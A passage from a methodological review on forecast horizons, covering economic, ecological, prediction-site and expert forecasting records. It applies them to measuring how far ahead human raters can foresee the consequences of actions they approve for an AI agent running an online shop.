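Suppose a forecaster foresees growth in the current quarter and the next two perfectly, and nothing after that. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, each quarter contributes to the variance of 2003 annual growth in proportion to its squared weight. The squared weights are 1, 4, 9, 16, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 44. In July 2002, 18 months before the end of 2003, the forecaster knows the first four terms and can account for 30/44 of the variance, or 68%. In January 2002, 24 months before the end, the forecaster knows only the first two terms and can account for 5/44, or 11%. Real forecasters are less accurate, but a horizon of two quarters for quarterly growth is still compatible with one of 18 months for annual growth.

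The three-quarter horizon for inflation is misleading in the same way. Breitung and Knüppel (2018) point out in *The trouble with predictions* that a year-on-year rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates. The rate three quarters from now therefore includes the current quarter's price rises, and a forecaster who knows about those but nothing about later quarters still has some skill. They conclude that forecasters may see slightly less far ahead for inflation than for GDP.

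A study of raters could easily repeat this mistake. If raters predict whether a schema change will have broken anything within three months, a failure in the first minute counts. A rater who can foresee only immediate failures will then seem to have foresight at three months. To avoid this, raters should predict whether new faults will appear between one check and the next.

Isiklar and Lahiri also compared the forecasts with other baselines, including growth in the year before the target year. American, Canadian, Danish and German forecasts beat this baseline even at 24 months, while Irish forecasts beat it only at 10 months or less. But the comparison is unfair to forecasters at long delays, because they don't know the previous year's growth until that year is over. When the baseline was growth two years before the target year, or average growth over ten years, the forecasts in most cases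 did better at every delay.

Isiklar and Lahiri's other main baseline was the forecasters' first prediction, made 24 months before the end of the year being forecast. For most countries, predictions made up to about 18 months before the end of the year were hardly more accurate than the first one. This shows that forecasters learned little of use in the first six months, but they may already have had some skill when they started. Isiklar and Lahiri also compared error sizes without a significance test, so a small advantage could lengthen their horizon but not Breitung and Knüppel's.

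We can infer little about a single rater's horizon from either figure. Both studies score the average of a panel's forecasts, which is often more accurate than the individual forecasts. The panelists were also professionals with plenty of time and published data, and they were forecasting whole economies rather than the effects of an action they had to approve.

Isiklar and Lahiri's design also shows when forecasters learned the most, because they repeatedly updated their predictions of the same event. In most countries the error fell fastest between 10 and 13 months before the end of the target year, around when the most heavily weighted quarter was beginning. A study of raters could do the same by asking them to predict a three-month outcome at approval and again after an hour, a day and a week. If their predictions improved most between the first hour and the first day, a second review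 after a day would be much more useful than one after an hour.

### Thresholds, feedback loops and blind spots

Ecologists use a looser definition. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines the *ecological forecast horizon* as how far ahead forecasts can be made before their average *forecast proficiency* falls below a threshold. Proficiency can be any measure of how good a forecast is, and the threshold is the level below which a forecast is no longer useful. Researchers can choose the threshold arbitrarily or take it from the performance of a simple statistical model. For practical forecasts, Petchey and colleagues prefer that the people who use the forecasts choose it before anyone builds a model. For an agent, this would mean asking the shop's owners, before the raters' results come in, how much foresight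 they expect from an approval.

One ecological case study reanalysed data on a plankton community taken from the Baltic Sea and kept in a laboratory for about eight years. It defined the forecast horizon as how far ahead predictions could be made before the $R^2$ between predicted and observed values fell below 0.6. Groups of organisms with more feeding links to other groups had somewhat shorter horizons, as one would expect if complexity shortens the horizon. But the evidence is weak, because there were only ten groups and the lowest p-value was 0.055.

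An earlier analysis of the same community had concluded that its dynamics were chaotic, with species abundances predictable only 15 to 30 days ahead. In a chaotic system a small error in the starting conditions grows exponentially. If the initial error is $\delta_0$ and it grows at rate $\lambda$, the horizon $T$ is the time at which it reaches the largest tolerable error $\Delta$:

$$\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

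When errors grow exponentially, the horizon increases only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better information extends it little. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely adds about ten days if errors double every day, and about ten minutes if they double every minute. A feedback loop of failed requests might behave like the faster case for a while, and more detail on the approval screen would then hardly extend the rater's horizon. Slowing the loop down, for example by limiting how often servers retry, would extend it more.

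Forecast skill doesn't always decline steadily with lead time. Petchey and colleagues describe forecast *blind spots*, lead times at which forecasts are poor even though they are good at shorter and longer ones. Suppose a report run on the last day of each month uses the column the agent proposes to delete. A rater who knows about the report can predict a failure on that day but have no idea what will go wrong in the three weeks before it.

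In such a case, a rater's foresight horizon, defined as the last delay at which skill is high enough, would be a month. Breitung and Knüppel's procedure would stop when skill first disappears, perhaps after a few days. Stopping at the first failure is better if people will treat an approval as covering everything up to the horizon.

Petchey and colleagues also recommend reporting uncertainty about the horizon itself. Proficiency at any given delay varies from one forecast to another, so the delay at which it crosses the threshold varies too, and a range reflects this better than a single date.

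### The limits of the system and of the forecaster

If a rater's predictions fail after a day, the rater may have missed something, or the outcome may have depended on events nobody could have foreseen. *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of horizon that help separate these explanations.

- The *potential horizon* is how far ahead a system would be predictable to someone with a perfect model of it and slightly imperfect knowledge of its starting state.
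- The *actual horizon* is how long real forecasts stay within a fixed error tolerance when compared with observations.
- The *relative horizon* is how long they stay more accurate than a reference forecast.

The content horizon and the skill horizon are both relative horizons, and so is a rater's foresight horizon.

Actual and relative horizons can differ enormously. Wesselkamp and colleagues tested a machine-learning model of soil temperature at 13 stations in France over 14 days. The tolerance for the actual horizon was 1.5 degrees, and the reference forecast for the relative horizon came from an established physical model. The median results were:

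| Soil layer | Actual horizon | Relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| First layer below | 14 days (the whole test) | 42 hours |
| Second layer below | 14 days (the whole test) | 4 days |

The machine-learning model had an early advantage that faded with time because it started from measured soil temperatures and the physical model didn't. Below the surface, temperature changes so slowly that a forecast can stay within 1.5 degrees with little skill. Likewise, a rater who approves everything from a mostly harmless agent will have a very long actual horizon but a relative horizon of zero. This test had only one starting date, so its specific numbers are weak evidence.

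An actual horizon is also very sensitive to the tolerance. In a test of a forest model, Wesselkamp and colleagues required forecasts of tree height to stay closer to the right productivity class than to a neighbouring one. Forecasts for Douglas fir failed this requirement from the start. Allowing an error of two classes instead of one extended the horizon for three of the five species to the end of the simulation.

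Wesselkamp and colleagues estimate a potential horizon by running the same model many times from slightly different starting states. The horizon is the time it takes for the runs to differ from each other about as much as the system normally varies over time. For a simulated pair of animal populations, this took 25 generations for one species and 27 for the other, but fewer than ten when the simulation started at certain other points in the seasonal cycle. They treat the potential horizon as an upper bound, but it applies only within the model, and any disturbance the model leaves out could make the real limit shorter.

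Something similar is possible for a rater. The shop could apply a proposed schema change to 50 copies of its software, feed each copy a different random stream of orders, and count how many break. If change $i$ breaks a share $p_i$ of its copies, the best prediction anyone can make at approval is $p_i$, which has an expected Brier score of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The highest achievable skill is then

$$\text{SS}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

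where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_i$. The delay at which this falls below the chosen margin is the potential horizon, and no rater with the same information can see further.

### A rater's horizon worked out

In an invented example, a rater judges 80 schema changes. For each change, the rater states the probability that a new fault will appear in each of five periods, ending one hour, one day, one week, one month and three months after the change. In each period, 20% of the changes cause a new fault, so the baseline Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

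| Delay | Rater's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| One day | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| One week | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| One month | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Three months | 0.165 | −0.03 |

The horizon is one month with a threshold of 0 and one day with a threshold of 0.3. Skill falls below 0.3 somewhere between a day and a week, but the data don't show where. A straight line between the two points crosses 0.3 at 4.8 days if the time axis is linear and at 3.4 days if it is logarithmic, so it's safer to report the horizon as "at least a day and less than a week".

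A significance test gives yet another answer. Suppose the rater's advantage over the baseline has a standard deviation of 0.15 across changes. With 80 independent changes, the standard error of the average advantage is 0.15/√80, or about 0.017. The advantage at one week is 0.16 − 0.125 = 0.035, about 2.1 standard errors, which is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The advantage at one month is 0.01, or 0.6 standard errors, which is not significant. Breitung and Knüppel's stepwise procedure would therefore stop at one month and report a horizon of one week. An average advantage of 0.01 would need about 610 changes to reach significance.

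Despite the negative score at three months, the rater may still be able to tell riskier changes from safer ones, but with too much confidence. For example, if their resolution were 0.020 and their calibration error 0.025, their skill score would be (0.020 − 0.025)/0.16 = −0.03. If the shop replaced each stated probability with the frequency of faults that had followed it in the past, the score could rise to as much as 0.020/0.16, or about 0.13.

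The potential horizon shows whether there is much to gain from a better rater. Suppose tests on copies of the software show that, in the period ending at one week, half of the changes never cause a new fault and the other half cause one in 40% of copies. The best possible Brier score is then the average of 0 and 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12, and the highest achievable skill is 0.25. The rater's 0.22 is close to that, so more training would barely help, and the shop would do better to make the changes easier to undo. At three months, the copies would make the future look more predictable than it is, because they can't include the code that other teams will write in the meantime.

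## Records of human forecasts at short and long range

Forecasting websites and expert panels have collected many thousands of probability forecasts of real events, made from a day to 25 years ahead. In some of these records, accuracy hardly falls as forecasts look further ahead, and in one it improves slightly. Part of the reason is that people ask different questions about the distant future than about next week. A study of raters that overlooked this could overestimate how far ahead they can foresee consequences.

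### Three comparisons on two websites

PredictionBook and Metaculus are websites where people, mostly hobbyists, give probabilities for future events. niplav collected about 44,000 forecasts on 13,356 PredictionBook questions and about 48,000 on 557 Metaculus questions. The Metaculus data were snapshots of the community's combined forecast, with at most 101 per question. niplav later repeated the analysis with a fuller Metaculus dataset of 228,872 forecasts on 916 questions.

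niplav measured how the Brier score changes with delay in three ways. One pools all the forecasts and fits a single line. Another gives each question one average score and compares questions that took a long time to resolve with questions that resolved quickly. The last fits a separate line to each question, comparing early forecasts with late ones, and averages the slopes. The table converts the results to the change in Brier score for every 100 days of extra delay, so a positive number means that accuracy gets worse.

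| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus | Metaculus, fuller data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | −0.0009 | +0.0015 | +0.0068 |
| Between questions | −0.0022 | −0.0005 | +0.0010 |
| Within questions | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.27 |

The time between a forecast and the question's resolution makes almost no difference to accuracy in the pooled data or when different questions are compared, and on PredictionBook the longer-range forecasts look slightly better. Neither between-question slope for Metaculus differs significantly from zero. Within a single question, though, earlier forecasts are clearly less accurate.

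The direction of the within-question slopes is more believable than their size. If they continued for much more than a year, Brier scores would exceed 1, which is impossible. A question whose error drops quickly over a few days gets a very steep line, and such lines can dominate the average. On PredictionBook the average slope was initially 1.37 per day, and it became plausible only after niplav left out questions with fewer than ten forecasts. There are also few long-range forecasts. The median delay was about four months on both sites, and fewer than a quarter of the forecasts were made more than a year ahead.

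niplav's estimates of PredictionBook's horizon differ even more than the summary table suggests. The table swaps the two sites for some estimates, and the 75 days it lists for PredictionBook is really the Metaculus figure. For PredictionBook, that exponential curve gives about 90 minutes, against the logistic curve's 18 years. With the fuller Metaculus data the two curves give 111 days and 638 days.

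### Why distant questions can look easier

Suppose forecasters answer two kinds of questions about the online shop. Some are about whether sales on a given day will be higher than the day before, which is close to a coin toss. Others are about whether the shop will still use the same payment company on a given date, which it almost certainly will. Suppose also that both kinds get harder as the date gets further away, but that most questions about the near future are about sales and most about the distant future are about the payment company.

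| Questions | Brier score at one week | Brier score at one year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily sales | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Payment company | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| All questions (80% sales at one week, 20% at one year) | 0.164 | 0.096 |

The overall score improves from 0.164 to 0.096 even though the forecasters got worse by 0.04 on both kinds of question, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Compared with random guessing, which scores 0.25, their apparent skill rises from 0.34 to 0.62. If each delay had equal numbers of both kinds of question, the overall score would worsen from 0.11 to 0.15.

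niplav thinks that something similar happened on PredictionBook, since accuracy improved with delay between questions and fell with delay within them, but suspects that it doesn't explain the whole pattern. niplav also cites an analysis by Charles Dillon (2021), who likewise found that forecasts with longer delays were more accurate, and that more experienced forecasters were less overconfident. Dillon's result would be easy to explain if experienced forecasters made more of the long-range forecasts, but niplav considers that unlikely.

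The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. niplav gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically for a while and then hangs still, so we can predict where it will be tomorrow but not exactly where it will be in a few seconds. Similarly, a rater might not know which pages will fail during the ten minutes a schema change takes to run, but be confident that all of them will work the next morning.

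A study of raters would suffer from the selection effect if it asked about unexpected crashes on the first day but about scheduled events, such as an expiring backup, in the third month. Comparing earlier and later forecasts of the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it measures something slightly different from a rater's foresight, because later forecasters have seen more news and a rater makes every prediction at the moment of approval. The closest equivalent for raters is to ask about the same action and the same kind of fault at several delays, and to score the predictions at each delay against the base rate for that delay.

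### Experts in Tetlock's earlier projects

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review by Luke Muehlhauser, reports forecast accuracy at different time ranges for two large projects run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the first, Expert Political Judgment, experts predicted outcomes such as whether a country's economic growth would accelerate. Tetlock published scores for short-term forecasts, one to two years ahead, and long-term forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. These scores correspond to the calibration error and resolution components of the Brier score.

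| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

In this project, the experts' resolution fell from 0.027 to 0.021, which means that the share of the variation in outcomes they predicted fell from about 16% to about 13%. Muehlhauser points out that this drop is smaller than people suggest when they cite the project, as they sometimes do, as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance within about five years.

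But the experts had little skill even in the short-term forecasts. Their resolution exceeded their calibration error by only 0.004 in those forecasts and fell 0.005 short of it in the long-term ones, giving skill scores of roughly 0.02 and −0.03. By this measure, their horizon was a year or two with a margin of zero, and they had no horizon with a margin of 0.05. They did much better than random guessing.

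The second project, the Good Judgment Project, was a tournament in which most questions resolved within six months. Its researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Open Philanthropy, citing an unpublished project report, says ordinary forecasters had an AUC near 0.5 about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters, the tournament's best performers, were well above 0.5 at that range and about as accurate as at 125 days. If raters differ this much, an average horizon will be misleading for many of them.

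### Nuclear weapons and borders up to 25 years ahead

The longest record of probability forecasts comes from a side project of Expert Political Judgment. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely 21 countries or groups were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters judged a mostly unchanged list of 21, along with 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

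Forecasters counted as specialists if they had worked on the topic professionally, and the others were well-educated generalists. There were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988, and 11 nuclear and 9 border specialists in 1997. The baseline below is hard to beat because it predicts the true frequency of change at each delay, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and delay | Events that happened | Baseline's Brier score | Generalists | Specialists |
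|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These scores imply that the nuclear specialists' skill was about 0.67 at 10 years and 0.50 at 25 years, while the generalists' was about 0.33 and 0.20. At five years, the event had happened for only one of the 42 nuclear questions, which is too few to estimate skill from rounded scores. On borders, both groups had a skill of about 0.35 at 5 and 10 years and 0.12 at 25. With a margin of 0.3, the horizon would be at least 25 years for nuclear specialists and 10 years for everyone else.

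Specialists did better on nuclear questions mainly because they distinguished more sharply between countries. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues add that the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

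Tetlock and colleagues discuss a possible explanation by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, that expertise helps most where causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everybody. Building a bomb requires certain materials and a government that wants one, so specialists know what to check, but borders change for too many different reasons for them to do the same. If this is right, knowing the shop's software should help a rater foresee faults further ahead when those faults have a few well-understood causes, such as an old program reading a deleted column. It may not help a rater predict how customers will react to a redesigned page.

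The scores overstate the evidence that anyone foresaw events 25 years ahead. The forecasts were cumulative, so a nuclear test in year 9 counted as a success at both 10 and 25 years. Only three of the five nuclear events were distinct, because both lists of forecasts included Pakistan and North Korea. India and Pakistan conducted tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, all within 10 years of the 1997 forecasts. Only North Korea's test came more than 10 years after a forecast, 18 years after four specialists made the 1988 forecasts. Correctly ruling out other countries also takes foresight, but many of those calls were easy.

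The significance test for the specialists' advantage has the same weakness. It treats 126 combinations of question and delay as separate observations, even though the three delays for any one country overlap.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and say they chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They also note that the forecasters worked quickly, at about one country a minute. That is closer to the pace of answering an approval prompt than most expert forecasting is, and it suggests that someone with years of background knowledge can sometimes predict well without much time to think.

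A good record on common outcomes is also weak evidence about rare disasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score on the nuclear war questions of 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

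They recommend the logarithmic score for such outcomes, which is $-\ln(f)$ if an event with stated probability $f$ happens and $-\ln(1-f)$ if it doesn't. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 of someone who gave it 10%, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3. If an agent could wipe the shop's entire customer database, the logarithmic score would be a better test of whether raters take that possibility seriously enough, although neither score can test this until something of the kind has happened.

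### How risk adds up over time

Long-range forecasts can also go wrong because people add up risk badly. If an event has probability $f$ in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^T$$

An event with a 1% chance each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once over 100 years. Someone who added the yearly risks would get 100%, and someone who averaged them would get 1%.

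Tetlock and colleagues tested how closely their forecasters followed the formula by treating each five-year forecast as one period. Under the formula, a forecaster who gave 20% for 5 years should have given 36% for 10 years and 67% for 25. On average, the 10- and 25-year forecasts differed from the formula's values by 0.08 and from simple addition by 0.10, so the formula described them somewhat better.

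Most forecasters who began with at least 10% raised their forecasts too little at longer delays. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stay anchored to their first number. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. The average difference of 0.08 probably makes the forecasters look better than they were, because 65% of all judgments were zero and both methods predict that a forecast of zero stays at zero. The scale allowed only steps of 0.1, and forecasters were instructed to round very small risks down.

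The same mistake would matter a great deal when people approve an agent's actions. If a change has a 1% chance of causing a new fault each day, it has about a 60% chance of causing at least one within 90 days. A rater who estimates the risk at about 1% for one day and 5% for three months may be right about the first figure and far too low on the second. Risk also accumulates across actions. If fifty approvals each carry an independent 1% risk of damage, the chance that at least one causes damage is about 39%, even though each looked safe.

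An approval screen could do this arithmetic for the rater, but only if the risk stays constant. Many software changes probably cause most of their faults soon after release, in which case the formula overestimates the later risk. Tetlock and colleagues raise the same objection to their own test, since the risk of a border change may vary over the years.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Old long-range forecasts may be a poor substitute for waiting 25 years for new results. Governments and companies have published such forecasts for decades, and Open Philanthropy wanted to use them to find out how accurate predictions at least ten years ahead tend to be. Muehlhauser concluded that they could teach very little about this.

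Many recorded forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable". Others are precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted about 232 million Americans aged 14 and older by 2000, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

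Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Old forecasts rarely have a baseline either, so nobody can tell whether the predictions were difficult. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check the results.

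Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts. One of the study's problems was that it treated each forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the deep-space antennas that would stand at three sites in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had already been there in 1972.

Approval logs have nearly all of these faults. An entry such as "approved, looks fine" doesn't record what the rater expected, how likely they thought it was or when they expected it to happen by. The shop couldn't work out a horizon from such entries, however many it collected.

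### Forecasts about AI and with its help

Raters of AI agents have the further problem that the agents change quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict long-term risks and shorter-term developments. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

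Newer forecasts still vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median forecast for a hard programming test was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best system to score at least 60% by 2030.

These are forecasts of benchmark scores, not of what an agent will do to a database. Still, a rater who relies on what agents couldn't do last year may overlook a consequence that depends on a new ability.

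AI can also help people forecast, so a study has to choose whether to measure a rater's horizon with or without that help. So far, AI systems on their own do not seem to match the best people. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots as of May 2026, though the bots were improving. Many claims that bots had caught up came from tests on questions that had already resolved, and those results have not reliably held up on live questions.

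These comparisons also contain little about long delays. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasting, have resolved, mostly those with the shortest delays. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it argues that superforecasters and AI should work together, which is a reasonable opinion, but one that a contest between people and bots doesn't test.

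A simple calculation shows when the combination would help. Suppose a rater gives probability $a$, an AI gives $b$, and the final forecast is their average. For an outcome $y$, the squared error is

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

Averaging the rater's forecast with the AI's gives a squared error lower than the mean of their two squared errors by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If both have a Brier score of 0.12 and their forecasts always differ by 0.2, the average scores 0.11. Against a baseline of 0.16, skill rises from 0.25 to 0.31. If the required skill is 0.3, averaging alone would bring the delay within the rater's horizon. Averaging doesn't help if the rater copies the AI's forecast, and it helps little if the two make the same mistakes. That could be a problem if the assistant runs on the same model as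 the agent.

A study can measure raters' unassisted and assisted horizons by asking for a probability before they see the AI assistant's estimate and again afterwards. If the shop's approval screen will show such an estimate, the assisted horizon is the relevant one for setting limits on the agent. The unassisted horizon shows how much protection would remain if the assistant missed something. The assisted horizon would need measuring again whenever the assistant changed.

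### Predicting the world and predicting an action's effects

Nearly all of these records concern what will happen, whereas a rater needs to know what difference an action will make. Tetlock and colleagues discuss this limitation, which another commentator, Paul Poast, had raised. A policymaker might like to know that Iran has a 30% chance of openly becoming a nuclear power within a year. It would be far more useful to know how that chance would change if the United States eased sanctions or threatened an attack. For a rater, the corresponding quantity is

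$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{approve}) - P(\text{fault} \mid \text{reject})$$

A rater can forecast faults well without knowing anything about this difference. Suppose the shop's website breaks in 30% of busy weeks and 5% of quiet ones, and half of all weeks are busy. The overall rate is 17.5%, and always predicting it gives a Brier score of 0.144. A rater who predicts 30% in busy weeks and 5% in quiet ones scores 0.129, a skill of about 0.11, without reading any requests. If the required margin is 0.1, that rater is credited with a foresight horizon of at least a week.

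A baseline that uses the calendar would remove this false skill. It still wouldn't show whether a change caused the fault that followed, because the shop sees only what happened after its decision. Finding out requires a comparison with similar weeks in which the change didn't go ahead.

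## Experiments in which people predict what an intervention will do

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets an intervention and who doesn't, then compare the two groups. The difference is an estimate of the intervention's effect, and researchers can score people's predictions against it. Economists have collected tens of thousands of such predictions over the past decade. The average of many predictions is often informative, but one person's prediction is much less so.

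### Why the comparison has to be random

Let $Y(1)$ be what happens if a schema change goes ahead and $Y(0)$ what happens if it doesn't. The shop sees only one of the two, so it can't observe the change's effect, $Y(1)-Y(0)$. It can estimate the average effect of many changes by comparing weeks with a change to weeks without one, but the comparison may be misleading:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{change}]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{none}]}_{\text{difference the shop sees}} = \text{average effect} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid\text{change}]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid\text{none}]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

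Suppose again that half of all weeks are busy, that something breaks in 30% of busy weeks and 5% of quiet ones, and that a schema change adds 4 percentage points to the risk in either kind of week. The shop makes a schema change in half of all weeks.

| How the shop picks the weeks | Breakage with a change | Breakage without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of changes in quiet weeks | 14% | 25% | −11 points |
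| By tossing a coin | 21.5% | 17.5% | +4 points |

If staff save their changes for quiet weeks, the changes seem to prevent breakage. A rater who learned from this record would confidently predict the wrong effect. Assigning changes by coin toss makes the last term of the equation zero on average, so the comparison gives the true effect.

Without a comparison group, researchers can score predictions only against what happened after an action, not against the action's effect. In *Edustories* (2026), experts read real classroom cases and predicted whether the outcome was a failure, a short-term success or a long-term success. They were right 57% to 64% of the time, and most of their mistakes were predicting short-term success in cases that failed. But a pupil's behaviour might have improved whatever the teacher did, so an expert could score well by knowing which pupils tend to improve.

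### Forecasting trials that began years ago

*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (Bernard and Schoenegger, 2024) is the largest test of how well people foresee long-run effects. In it, 511 people predicted the short-run and long-run effects of seven randomized trials that had each followed participants for at least five years. The 511 people were academics, lay people recruited online, and experienced forecasters with good records on public forecasting sites. They made 25,980 forecasts, about 51 each.

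A forecast of a ten-year effect normally takes ten years to score. Bernard avoided the wait by choosing trials that had started long before but whose long-run results were not yet public. He explains in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a page on the research funding site Manifund, that the only public results came from early in each trial, typically two years after it began. Predicting the year-ten result was therefore like making an eight-year forecast, but he could score it as soon as he received the new data.

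Bernard argues that these are real long-run forecasts because no participant could know what had happened in the trials since the early results. But participants did know about outside events, such as whether there had been a recession or a pandemic, which somebody predicting incomes eight years ahead wouldn't know. His design may therefore make people look somewhat more far-sighted than they are.

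Economists can also avoid waiting by matching published study plans with results that have since come out. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) does this to test AI forecasters, but only 39 of its 100 candidate records met the requirements for when the results first appeared and how detailed the plan was.

### What the scores reward

Participants gave a best guess and a range of likely effects, and Bernard's preferred measure of accuracy uses the whole range. It is a logarithmic score, $\ln f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the probability density the forecaster assigned to $y$, the effect measured in the trial. Higher scores are better.

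Suppose two people both predict that a treatment will raise incomes by 0.1 standard deviations, and the trial finds a rise of 0.3. Both have an absolute error of 0.2. The more confident person gave a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 and gets a log score of −5.9. The other gave a standard deviation of 0.2 and gets 0.2. If the trial had found exactly 0.1, the confident person would have scored better, with 2.1 against 0.7.

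On Manifund, Bernard reported that academics and experienced forecasters beat lay people on both absolute error and the logarithmic score, taking short-run and long-run effects together. Experienced forecasters beat academics only on the logarithmic score, which means they were no better at guessing the most likely effect but were better at judging how wrong they might be. All groups were overconfident, but experienced forecasters were the least so.

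Bernard hoped to recruit 30 experienced forecasters at about $100 each, but he had spent only $1,100 when he reported the results, enough to pay 11.

Bernard and Schoenegger also found that neither academics nor experienced forecasters consistently outperformed a set of simple benchmarks. This matters more for a foresight horizon, because beating lay people doesn't show foresight if a simple rule does just as well. If foresight requires a positive skill score, their study gives no reliable evidence that people could foresee these effects several years ahead, even though the academics were the sort of people who advise governments on such programmes.

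Bernard and Schoenegger randomly gave some participants advice on good forecasting, more details of the intervention, or a description of where the trial took place. They found no improvement in accuracy from any of these. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, approved far fewer unsafe actions when they saw more detail. Their task was to notice that a request broke a rule, and the detail included the rule. Extra text on an approval screen may therefore help raters detect a problem even if it doesn't help them predict an action's consequences.

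### How fast statistical forecasts get worse

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard also measured how errors grow with delay, but used a statistical method instead of human forecasters. The method, called a *surrogate index*, works in three steps.

1. Take a set of people outside the trial whose short-run and long-run outcomes are both known, and fit a model that predicts the long-run outcomes from the short-run ones.
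2. Apply the model to everyone in the trial, using only their short-run outcomes.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average prediction for the treated group.

Bernard used data from eight trials of programmes such as cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming in poorer countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. He could forecast the same long-run effect over different delays. For example, he could predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years from the first two years of data, a delay of eight years, or from the first six, a delay of four. Comparing forecasts of the same effect avoids the selection problem that made distant questions look easy on PredictionBook.

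With effects measured in standard deviations, the squared error rose by 0.0009 for each extra year of delay. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no loss of accuracy or with a much faster loss. The true long-run effects had a variance of 0.054, which is the squared error from always predicting the average effect. If the error starts at zero and grows steadily, as Bernard's model assumes, it reaches 0.054 after about 60 years at the central estimate and about 17 years at the upper end of the interval. The data stop at 20 years, so the 60-year figure is an extrapolation.

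Rethink Priorities also warns that researchers may be more likely to pay for a long follow-up when a trial's early results were strong. Long-run effects in such trials may be unusually easy to predict. The seven trials that Bernard and Schoenegger used could have this bias.

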